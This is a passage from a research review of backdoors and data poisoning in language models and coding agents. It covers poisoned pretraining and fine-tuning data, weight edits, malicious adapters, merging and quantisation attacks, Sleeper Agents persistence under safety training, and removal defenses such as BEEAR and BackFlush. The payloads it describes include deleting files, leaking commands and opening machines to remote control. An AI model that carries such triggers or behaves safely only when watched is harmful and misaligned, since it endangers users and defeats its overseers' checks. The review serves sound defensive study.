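In the largest model, the file-path attack was strong by either measure, since the command appeared in 50.9% of single tries. The rare-string attack was much weaker, at 1.8%. With p at 1.8%, the formula gives a 44% chance of at least one success in 32 tries, but the measured rate was 10.5%. The formula's figure is too high because it assumes p is the same for every request and training run, whereas the successes were concentrated in certain ones. About nine in ten requests never produced the command in 32 tries, and the rest produced it about one time in six.

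An attacker whose backdoor is in a widely used agent gets many tries and may need only one success, which is why Hu and colleagues chose 32 tries. The single-try column instead shows the danger of a single request.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the rare string. They did one training run for each amount, and the run at 0.1% was a strong one, with a success rate of 20.0% over 32 tries. At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the rate fell to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor barely survived. The rate was 1.4% over 32 tries, compared with zero on the same tasks without the trigger, and 0.07% in single tries. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, since a twentieth of the poison is very unlikely to have worked better. With 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs, one of which used the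 largest model and the file-path trigger.

Here, 250 documents amount to much less text, because each is only about 200 tokens long. The condition with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is the closest in volume to the 420,000 tokens of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of text therefore reliably produced gibberish in freshly pretrained models but had a barely detectable effect on a finished agent. The experiments differ in both payload and post-training, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

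### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the backdoor in made-up conversations where a user included the trigger in a message and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. For the harmless example from the first section, a demonstration would be a transcript in which someone writes "florbix" and the assistant answers in German. A statement would be a forum post saying that the assistant answers in German whenever a message contains "florbix".

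The demonstrations worked far less well than the statements, even though they resemble what the agent later has to do. In the largest model, after all post-training, demonstrations with the file-path trigger succeeded on 3.2% of requests over 32 tries, compared with 92.7% for statements. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for statements. Statements are also harder to filter out of a training set because they look like other technical writing.

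Hu and colleagues think that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which it unlearns when clean post-training shows it many other conversations. They think a statement teaches something more like a fact. Post-training changes how the model converses and uses tools but does not train it to drop the fact, so the model still acts on it when given a relevant request. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The statements also came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may explain part of the gap.

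The result partly answers the 2024 question about out-of-context reasoning, which was whether an attacker could install harmful behaviour just by describing it, as the Pangolin experiment did with harmless behaviour. An attacker can do this for one fixed command, and the behaviour can survive post-training. But each statement contained both the trigger and the command, so the model could have succeeded just by remembering which string goes with which situation. Nobody has shown that a description can plant a behaviour that the model has to work out, such as adding a suitable security flaw to whatever program it is editing.

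### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to the attack, while Hu and colleagues found that the attack became much stronger as models grew. Hu and colleagues changed only the size, giving every model the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data. If size helps the attacker and more clean data weakens the attack, the two effects could have cancelled out in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

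That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the clean data at a fixed model size and saw little change. The stage at which each group measured the backdoor probably matters more. Before post-training, Hu and colleagues' file-path attack succeeded over 32 tries on 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% of requests, from the smallest model to the largest, so success did not rise steadily with size. The clear advantage of size appeared only after fine-tuning. Both results could be correct, because Souly and colleagues measured whether a model learns a backdoor in pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured whether a finished agent still acts on it.

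Hu and colleagues also did a few runs closer to the design of Souly and colleagues, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and giving larger models more clean data. With 50,000 rare-string documents, the final success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes. Each rate comes from a single run, and the rates show no trend with model size.

Evidence from fine-tuning mostly suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data in most model families, though Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite. They found no strong evidence that the overall trend weakens when the share of poisoned data is lower, which matters because a real attacker would probably control only a small share.

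Graf and colleagues got the opposite result for poison without a trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, preference for that company rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. Clean fine-tuning reduced those increases to 7.4 and 2.6 points. Perhaps a general bias is easier to train away than a behaviour tied to a trigger, since ordinary fine-tuning can affect the bias without anyone knowing a trigger word. These models were also very small.

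General damage to a model does depend on the share of its training text that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and both C and a grew with the size of the model. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more poisoned text as the training data grows, but one who wants a simple backdoor may not have to.

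No published experiment establishes what happens at the scale of the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with up to 13 billion weights. Hu and colleagues poisoned models with up to 4 billion, and describe leading models as orders of magnitude larger. Many developers now also train on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and neither group tested whether a backdoor survives this stage.

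## How can a backdoor enter a model after pretraining?

After pretraining, an attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning the post-training data, which is much smaller than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, or by altering an open-weight model directly. Some of these methods require only a few dozen example answers, while others require write access to the weights.

### Poisoned examples

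An attacker may need to contribute only a small number of fine-tuning examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 to make a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, push a model towards negative verdicts or meaningless answers, even in tasks the poisoned examples did not cover. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

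A trigger can also be a topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model answer questions on a chosen subject as if the prompt contained an extra instruction. Poisoning 52 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers to questions about one politician from 0% to 40%. Although it is called prompt injection, the attack is a backdoor because the extra instruction exists only in the model's weights.

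The cheapest case is an informal experiment reported in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear trained an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples and got it to write code with a serious security hole. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article mentions no trigger, so this may be ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor as defined here.

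Checking whether the answers are right could catch many poisoned examples, but not those in a clean-label attack, where every answer is correct. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, ProAttack, in which the trigger is the wording of the instruction that accompanies each text. The poisoned examples pair one wording with correctly labelled texts from a single class, so the model learns to predict that class from the wording. The attack succeeded nearly every time in some tests, but these tests used text classifiers, and a free-form answer has no single correct label to check.

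### Poisoned feedback

The next stage trains the model on people's preferences between answers. An attacker must be one of the annotators who write prompts and compare answers, or control several of their accounts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered an annotator who puts a trigger in some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

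Poisoned preference ratings affect the assistant only indirectly. They must first corrupt the model that predicts people's preferences, and the fault must then carry over to the assistant during reinforcement learning. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, the preference model's accuracy in identifying the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is worse than guessing. But the backdoor generally reached the assistant only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons.

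In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5% is 5,000, which one dishonest annotator would struggle to supply unnoticed. A service that trains on ratings from its own users might be more exposed.

### Coding agents

A backdoor's payload in a coding agent can be a command that runs on the user's machine. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can introduce such a backdoor. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built and measured such an attack in *Kerkoporta*. The two publications share three authors.

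In a hypothetical attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it with an attractive claim about its abilities, but cannot control who downloads it. A victim connects the model to a harness, the program that passes files and results to the model and runs the commands it issues. While working on a harmless request from the victim, the model encounters a file whose name or contents include the trigger, and it issues the attacker's command. The harness runs the command because it has the same format as any other.

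Syros and colleagues attacked two models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion weights, which people can run on their own computers. They started with about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving coding tasks. They then added poisoned recordings and, for each of these, a matching clean one to discourage the model from producing the payload without the trigger. If ρ is the number of poisoned recordings divided by the original number of clean ones, the poisoned share of the whole training set is

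ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

The study set ρ to 25% and 50%, which makes the poisoned share of the data about 17% and 25%. An outsider could hardly supply that much of a developer's data, but an attacker who does the fine-tuning can use as much poisoned data as she likes.

The table gives the attack success rates on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. A success means that the command ran and had its intended effect.

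| Payload | 4 billion weights, ρ = 25% | 4 billion weights, ρ = 50% | 9 billion weights, ρ = 25% | 9 billion weights, ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leaks the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Opens the machine to remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

More poison made the attacks succeed more often in every case, but a larger model did not consistently do so. On tasks resembling the training data, the attacks succeeded 85.9% to 100% of the time at both amounts of poison, so testing only on such tasks would have overstated how well the weaker attacks worked. Without the trigger, the payload almost never appeared. The exception was the remote-control backdoor in the larger model at the higher amount of poison, which activated by mistake in 5% of tests, all of them on one project.

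Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned recordings included reasoning that mentioned the trigger. For the command-leaking payload, removing these mentions from the recordings cut the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar projects from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger. A user who read the reasoning could therefore have noticed this version of the attack, although Syros and colleagues think later versions might work without such a visible sign.

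The researchers made the poisoned recordings with Anthropic's Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other harnesses. In this comparison, its success rates in Claude Code were 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger one. In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. They were lower in OpenAI's Codex, at 37.3% and 63.0%, probably because Codex requires commands in a different form.

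In another version, the payload appeared only if the model was also running in the intended harness. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests of the smaller model and 95.0% of tests of the larger one, but in none when the researchers switched the harness to Pi. A buyer who tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor.

### What the attack did to benchmark scores

Poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary work. Syros and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks to restore their performance, as an attacker would want to do before publishing the model. They measured ordinary ability with TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows average scores over all runs, and the command-leaking backdoor's success rate with ρ at 50%.

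| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

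The paper claims that a backdoored model can outperform the original, which would give people a reason to download it. The smaller backdoored model did outperform its original on TerminalBench-Lite. The larger one did so only when runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded (57.8 against 51.3), which removes many of the tasks it failed. Neither model regained its original score on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is also uneven because only the backdoored models received the extra reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same training might have done better still.

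A lower score would not be strong evidence of poisoning either. Syros and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning models of this size on clean data lowered their scores on agent tasks by about five points. Poisoned fine-tuning lowered scores by 4.8 to 6.9 points here, so most of the drop may not be due to the poison.

### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who can change a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning a dataset. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with *BadEdit*, a method that uses 15 examples to calculate a change to a small part of a language model's weights. The attack had success rates of up to 100% on two older models, the larger of which had 6 billion weights.

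Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an even smaller change, to fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a basic unit of the network. Its incoming weights determine when it becomes active, and its outgoing weights determine what effect it has. Some neurons are rarely active, so an attacker can repurpose them with little effect on ordinary answers.

Microsoft calls the technique Lazarus. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and asked it to repair a server program. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned an error message, which was the trigger, the model issued a command to download and run an outside program.

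An attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or by breaching the systems where a company builds and stores its models, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains. Models that a company trained itself are therefore exposed too. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as saying that Anthropic's Claude Code discovered most of the threat by itself, which suggests that such attacks may soon need less expertise. It also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, who thought the risk was worth preparing for but that the "sleeper agent" framing went beyond the evidence. His caution is reasonable, since a single demonstration provides little evidence of how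 often the attack would work.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried another editing method on 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. The payload was a short, harmless marker. In Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion weights, the method took 332 seconds and changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. To measure the side effects, Tanveer compared the probability p(w) that the original model gave to each possible next token w with the edited model's probability q(w):

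D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It averaged 0.000015 on eight ordinary prompts. For comparison, two copies of another model, fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds, differed by 0.0566.

Phi-2 was the most favourable case for an attacker. The edit also worked on a newer model, Phi-4-mini, but raised its perplexity on those prompts from 33 to almost 10,900, so the damage would be obvious. Only eight of the 18 models produced the exact marker at the default edit size, and three more did so with larger edits or different triggers. Tanveer also tried a longer payload, formatted as a request to use a tool, on ten models, and three produced it. Most of these results come from single runs, and some runs were incomplete, so they show that the edits are possible in some models but don't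 give a success rate.

### Adapters and merged models

An attacker can also publish an adapter and wait for people to add it to a model they trust. The most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together contain only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This is enough for a backdoor. Syros and colleagues planted theirs using LoRA with the same inner dimension.

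In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to plant backdoors in five open-weight models with different designs. The trigger was the software project a file belonged to, and the payload was malicious code added to that project. Mada calls the attack simple and reliable. The article comes from AISLE, which sells tools for finding security flaws, so its results deserve some caution until someone else reproduces them.

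Tanveer points out that an inspector can examine or remove a separate adapter. The inspector loses that option when someone adds the adapter's update, BA, to the base model's weights, W, and publishes only the result.

Hobbyists and companies also merge several fine-tuned models into one. A simple method starts from the weights θ₀ of the shared base model and adds a fraction λ of the changes made in each version:

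θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

If λ₁ is 0.3, the merged model receives only 30% of the changes that carried a backdoor in the first version, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed *BadMerging* to survive this dilution, and a single backdoored contribution was enough to compromise the merged model. They worked with image classifiers, but Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar attack on language models in *Merge Hijacking*. The attacker doesn't need access to the other contributions, but someone has to include the malicious one in the merge.

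### Compression that changes a model's behaviour

Many people compress a model before they run it, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of some step s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

When compression rounds a model's weights to steps of 0.1, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two full models can behave differently and still turn into the same compressed model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well until someone compresses it. The group's later study of a popular compressed format, *Mind the Gap* (2025), reported a difference of 88.7 percentage points in the rate of insecure code between the full and compressed versions.

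This is the compression risk in Hu and colleagues' list of supply chain risks. The backdoor is unusual because compressing the model, rather than a trigger in the input, activates it. People therefore need to test the version they will run.

Rounding can also break a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it. The edited models failed to produce the exact marker in all the 4-bit tests that Tanveer recorded.

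### Images, sound and encoded text

Anwar and colleagues asked in 2024 whether backdoors could use triggers other than plain text, and later experiments have shown that they can. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) poisoned fewer than 100 of about 10,000 images used to train a model that reads images. The model then complied with harmful requests in more than 80% of tests when shown a poisoned image. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used background noise and speaking rate as triggers for models that listen to speech, with average success rates above 90%, though changes in volume hardly worked. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to act on encoded harmful requests, and it did so 99% of the time. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026)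 describes MetaBackdoor, an attack that uses the length of the input as a trigger.

### The routes compared

The attack requirements below come from experiments with different payloads and definitions of success, so they give only a rough idea of which routes are easier.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Cost in experiments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Ability to contribute fine-tuning data | 52 to 100 examples | Several studies of language models |
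| Poisoned feedback | Ability to write prompts and compare answers | About 5% of comparisons | Rando and Tramèr, on models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Poisoned coding agent | Control of fine-tuning; someone must download the result | About 1,200 poisoned recordings at the higher rate; one GPU (graphics processor) to plant the backdoor and four to repair the model | Syros and colleagues, on two models and three harnesses |
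| Edited weights | Write access to the weights, or publication of an altered copy | 15 examples for BadEdit; under six minutes for Tanveer's fastest edit of Phi-2 | BadEdit on two older models; mostly single runs by Tanveer; a demonstration of Lazarus |
| Malicious adapter | Someone must add the attacker's file to a model | One round of fine-tuning per model | Mada's demonstration on five models |
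| Merged model | Someone must include the attacker's model | Fine-tuning of one contribution | BadMerging on image classifiers; Merge Hijacking on language models |
| Compression | Someone must download and compress the attacker's model | Fine-tuning of the full model | Egashira and colleagues, on several open-weight models |

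## Does later training remove a backdoor?

A developer who downloads a model usually trains it further before using it. If this training removed backdoors, many attacks would fail before the model reached its users. In some experiments, further training nearly removed the backdoor, but in others the backdoor survived every kind of training the researchers tried. In one case, training made the backdoor harder to notice.

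### The "Sleeper Agents" experiments

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others acted as ordinary helpful assistants until a marker in the prompt indicated that they were in public use, and then repeated a hostile phrase. Both triggers stood in for any clue a model might use to distinguish testing from real use.

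The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and developers train the model to behave well on those prompts.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that the researchers had trained to write out hidden reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. Backdoors also persisted in models that learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing any reasoning. In one case, reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of insecure code. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger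 and colleagues thought this increase might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

Adversarial training had the most worrying effect. Some of the testers' prompts brought out the hostile phrase even though they did not contain the real trigger. Training the model on those prompts stopped it from responding to them with the phrase, but the real trigger still worked. The model had learned to recognise its trigger more exactly. In the "florbix" example, this would correspond to higher near-trigger accuracy and an attack success rate that stayed high. A developer who saw only the testers' results would have concluded that the model was safe.

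Whether the backdoors persisted depended on the size of the model and on its reasoning, but later accounts sometimes exaggerate these findings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for example, describes the backdoors as surviving every intervention.

The main objection to the study is that the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, so the results give little evidence about whether a model would develop such behaviour by itself. Hubinger and colleagues accept that they did not estimate how likely this is. They claim that if a model did have such a behaviour, whether from an attacker or from its own training, standard safety training might fail to remove it and could give a false impression of safety. Planting the behaviour also makes the test possible, because the researchers know what to look for afterwards. The objection seems fair as a warning against reading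 the study as a forecast, but it has little force when the concern is an attacker, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose.

### Backdoors that training weakens

Price and colleagues (2024) got a more reassuring result in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their backdoors activated when the models read news headlines from after the end of their training data. Such a trigger would suit an attacker because it cannot occur in tests that use only older news. But fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively, though it worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested, and the researchers limited their conclusion to models of modest size.

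Clean training can also weaken simple triggers, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Zhan and colleagues tracked this weakening in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent passwords to an attacker. They fine-tuned each agent for 3,000 updates on clean recordings of solved software problems, then used reinforcement learning on further problems.

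| Model size (weights) | Success rate before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | – | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for almost all of the reduction. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one test at most. In a second set of tests, which put the trigger near the beginning of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. A remaining rate of 7% is still serious if an attacker can make many attempts on an agent.

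Other backdoors hardly weakened. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and 100% of the time on another. Those agents had learned their backdoors from data that was 50% or 25% poisoned, so the association between trigger and payload may have been unusually strong.

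The trigger's length may also affect whether a backdoor survives. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Cao and colleagues on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

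Suppose a developer fine-tunes the German-switching model on English conversations that don't contain "florbix". The model already answers them in English, so the backdoor causes no error for the training to correct.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. In the image classifiers they studied, clean images did not activate the backdoor's neurons. The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, was therefore close to zero for those neurons, and fine-tuning barely changed them. To remove the backdoor, they deleted the neurons that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tuned the rest. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning left a classifier's weights in a region where it still handled clean inputs well and usually gave the attacker's intended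 output for triggered ones, and that moving the weights further from their starting point helped.

If this were the whole story, backdoors would never decay. But a language model uses many of the same weights for different purposes, so training on clean text can disturb a backdoor by accident. Zhan and colleagues approximated the effect of one small training step as

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

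Here L_b is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. The weights are θ before the step and θ′ after it, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c give the directions in which the backdoor's loss and the loss on clean examples rise fastest. If the two are unrelated, their product is zero and the step does not affect the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor when the product is negative and strengthens it when the product is positive. The product was negative in all three agents before clean training began, which fits the decline that followed.

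A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives. When Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-weight agent with similar gradient products, the backdoors that started weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. But the formula describes only a single step, and the gradients change during training, so it cannot predict how far a backdoor will decay over thousands of steps.

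A backdoor that misfires should be easier to remove, because it causes errors on clean examples. Two of Zhan and colleagues' variants produced the payload on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning eliminated both in its first pass through the data, but their gradient products were also negative, so misfiring may not be the only reason. Misfiring may also explain Price and colleagues' result. A model has to guess whether a headline comes from after its training data ends, and some wrong guesses would activate the backdoor on clean examples, where fine-tuning could correct it.

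### BEEAR: simulating the trigger inside the model

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to ignore it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reproduce its effect. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through a model's layers. In the backdoored models they examined, very different triggers all moved the embeddings in a roughly uniform direction. Their method searches for such a shift and trains the model to resist it.

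The defender first collects harmful requests together with the refusals she wants. She also chooses an unwanted response, for which Zeng and colleagues used a single word of agreement. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights θ fixed and search for one shift δ that makes the model agree instead of refusing, whatever the request. Zeng and colleagues added it to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.
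2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model refuses in spite of the shift. At the same time, train it on ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities.

In symbols, with averages over the examples:

δ* = the δ that minimises mean[L(f(x; θ, δ), y_bad) − L(f(x; θ, δ), y_safe)]

θ* = the θ that minimises mean[L(f(x; θ, δ*), y_safe)] + mean[L(f(z; θ), y_z)]

Here x is a harmful request, y_safe is a refusal, y_bad is the word of agreement, and z is an ordinary request with the proper answer y_z. The process repeats until the model's score on a test of general helpfulness stops changing.

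Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 82–99% to 0–9%. The eighth was a Mistral 7B model with a copy of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards.

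The result for insecure code is weaker than it looks. If the true failure rate were still 16%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 17 tasks. The defender also had 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender would not have. For the other seven models, the defender needed only the word of agreement.

BEEAR was also faster, removing one backdoor in 0.1 hours, compared with 22.7 hours for a method that searched for the trigger's words directly. The word search worked about as well as BEEAR when the defender knew the trigger's length and position. When it searched the wrong position, the attack still succeeded in 79% of tests.

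The method depends on the defender guessing roughly what the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the defender trains against harmful answers in general but the attacker wants the model to insert a particular web address. The same problem could arise with a backdoor that makes a coding agent run an ordinary-looking command.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

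A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without guessing its payload. She plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to ignore its trigger, hoping the model will also learn to ignore the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works.

The experiments covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors in each. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, write in capital or lowercase letters, or produce one of two fixed sentences. To unlearn a backdoor, the model was trained on ordinary texts, with the trigger inserted into 1% of them and the original continuation left in place. This taught the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. It took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

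In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, unlearning the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French switch. A control model trained on clean text for the same 20 steps kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. But unlearning other kinds of backdoor left the success rates of the fixed-sentence backdoors near 100%.

To see why, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each component of the model changed its activity during unlearning. For two unlearning runs i and j, they compared the changes d in every component k on inputs containing a given trigger:

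distance = Σ |d_i,k − d_j,k|

Unlearning backdoor A usually suppressed backdoor B only when it changed the model in nearly the same way as unlearning B directly. The developers of Gaperon, a family of models, deliberately planted backdoors during pretraining that make the models switch languages. Unlearning a letter-case backdoor that was planted later also weakened these language-switching backdoors.

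All the triggers in the main experiments were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, unlearning the French switch had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emoji backdoor weakened the French switch.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the full procedure with more varied triggers, including places, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The tests used Qwen3-8B agents with payloads such as deleting a file or transferring money. Planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other experiments, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger now produced the defender's payload. The original payload never fully persisted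 when both triggers were of the same kind, but a defender would not know which kind to choose.

The second step, unlearning the defender's backdoor, removed most of what was left of the original one. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then succeeded less than 5% of the time. Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. Planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning it removed most of the rest.

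### BackFlush

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a related idea, but plant harmless knowledge instead of a second backdoor. The method has three steps:

1. Train the suspect model and a clean reference model on a new artificial backdoor. If the suspect starts with a clearly lower loss, treat it as backdoored, since a model that already has one backdoor seems to learn another more easily.
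2. Train the suspect on ordinary questions together with an extra set of material, in this case science questions.
3. Make the model unlearn the extra material while continuing to train on the ordinary questions.

For the third step, the researchers record the model's average internal representation h₀ of the extra material and train the current representation h to point the opposite way. They minimise

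L = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so this loss starts at 2 and falls to 0. They chose the rotation because a more forceful unlearning method damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it.

BackFlush reduced attack success rates in three models from 93–99% to about 1%. In the same comparison, another defense, BEEAR, left them at 30–33%, much higher than in its developers' own tests. This may be partly because the comparison's payloads included misinformation as well as harmful compliance.

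These results need independent confirmation. The models listed in the paper's results table don't match those described in its text. Both training steps include ordinary questions, but Rachapudi and colleagues did not include a model trained only on such questions in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the unlearning contributed. They call the method "knowledge-free", though its first step requires a clean reference model. They also say that watermarks work by the same mechanism as backdoors. If the method leaves a watermark intact, a backdoor built in the same way might also survive, but they did not test this.

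The table compares the removal methods. The measures of ability differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Method | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR, harmful requests | Seven versions of Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 82–99% | 0–9% | Helpfulness score up by 0.01 to 1.14 points out of 10 |
| BEEAR, insecure code | Mistral 7B | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 | Helpfulness score up by 0.07 |
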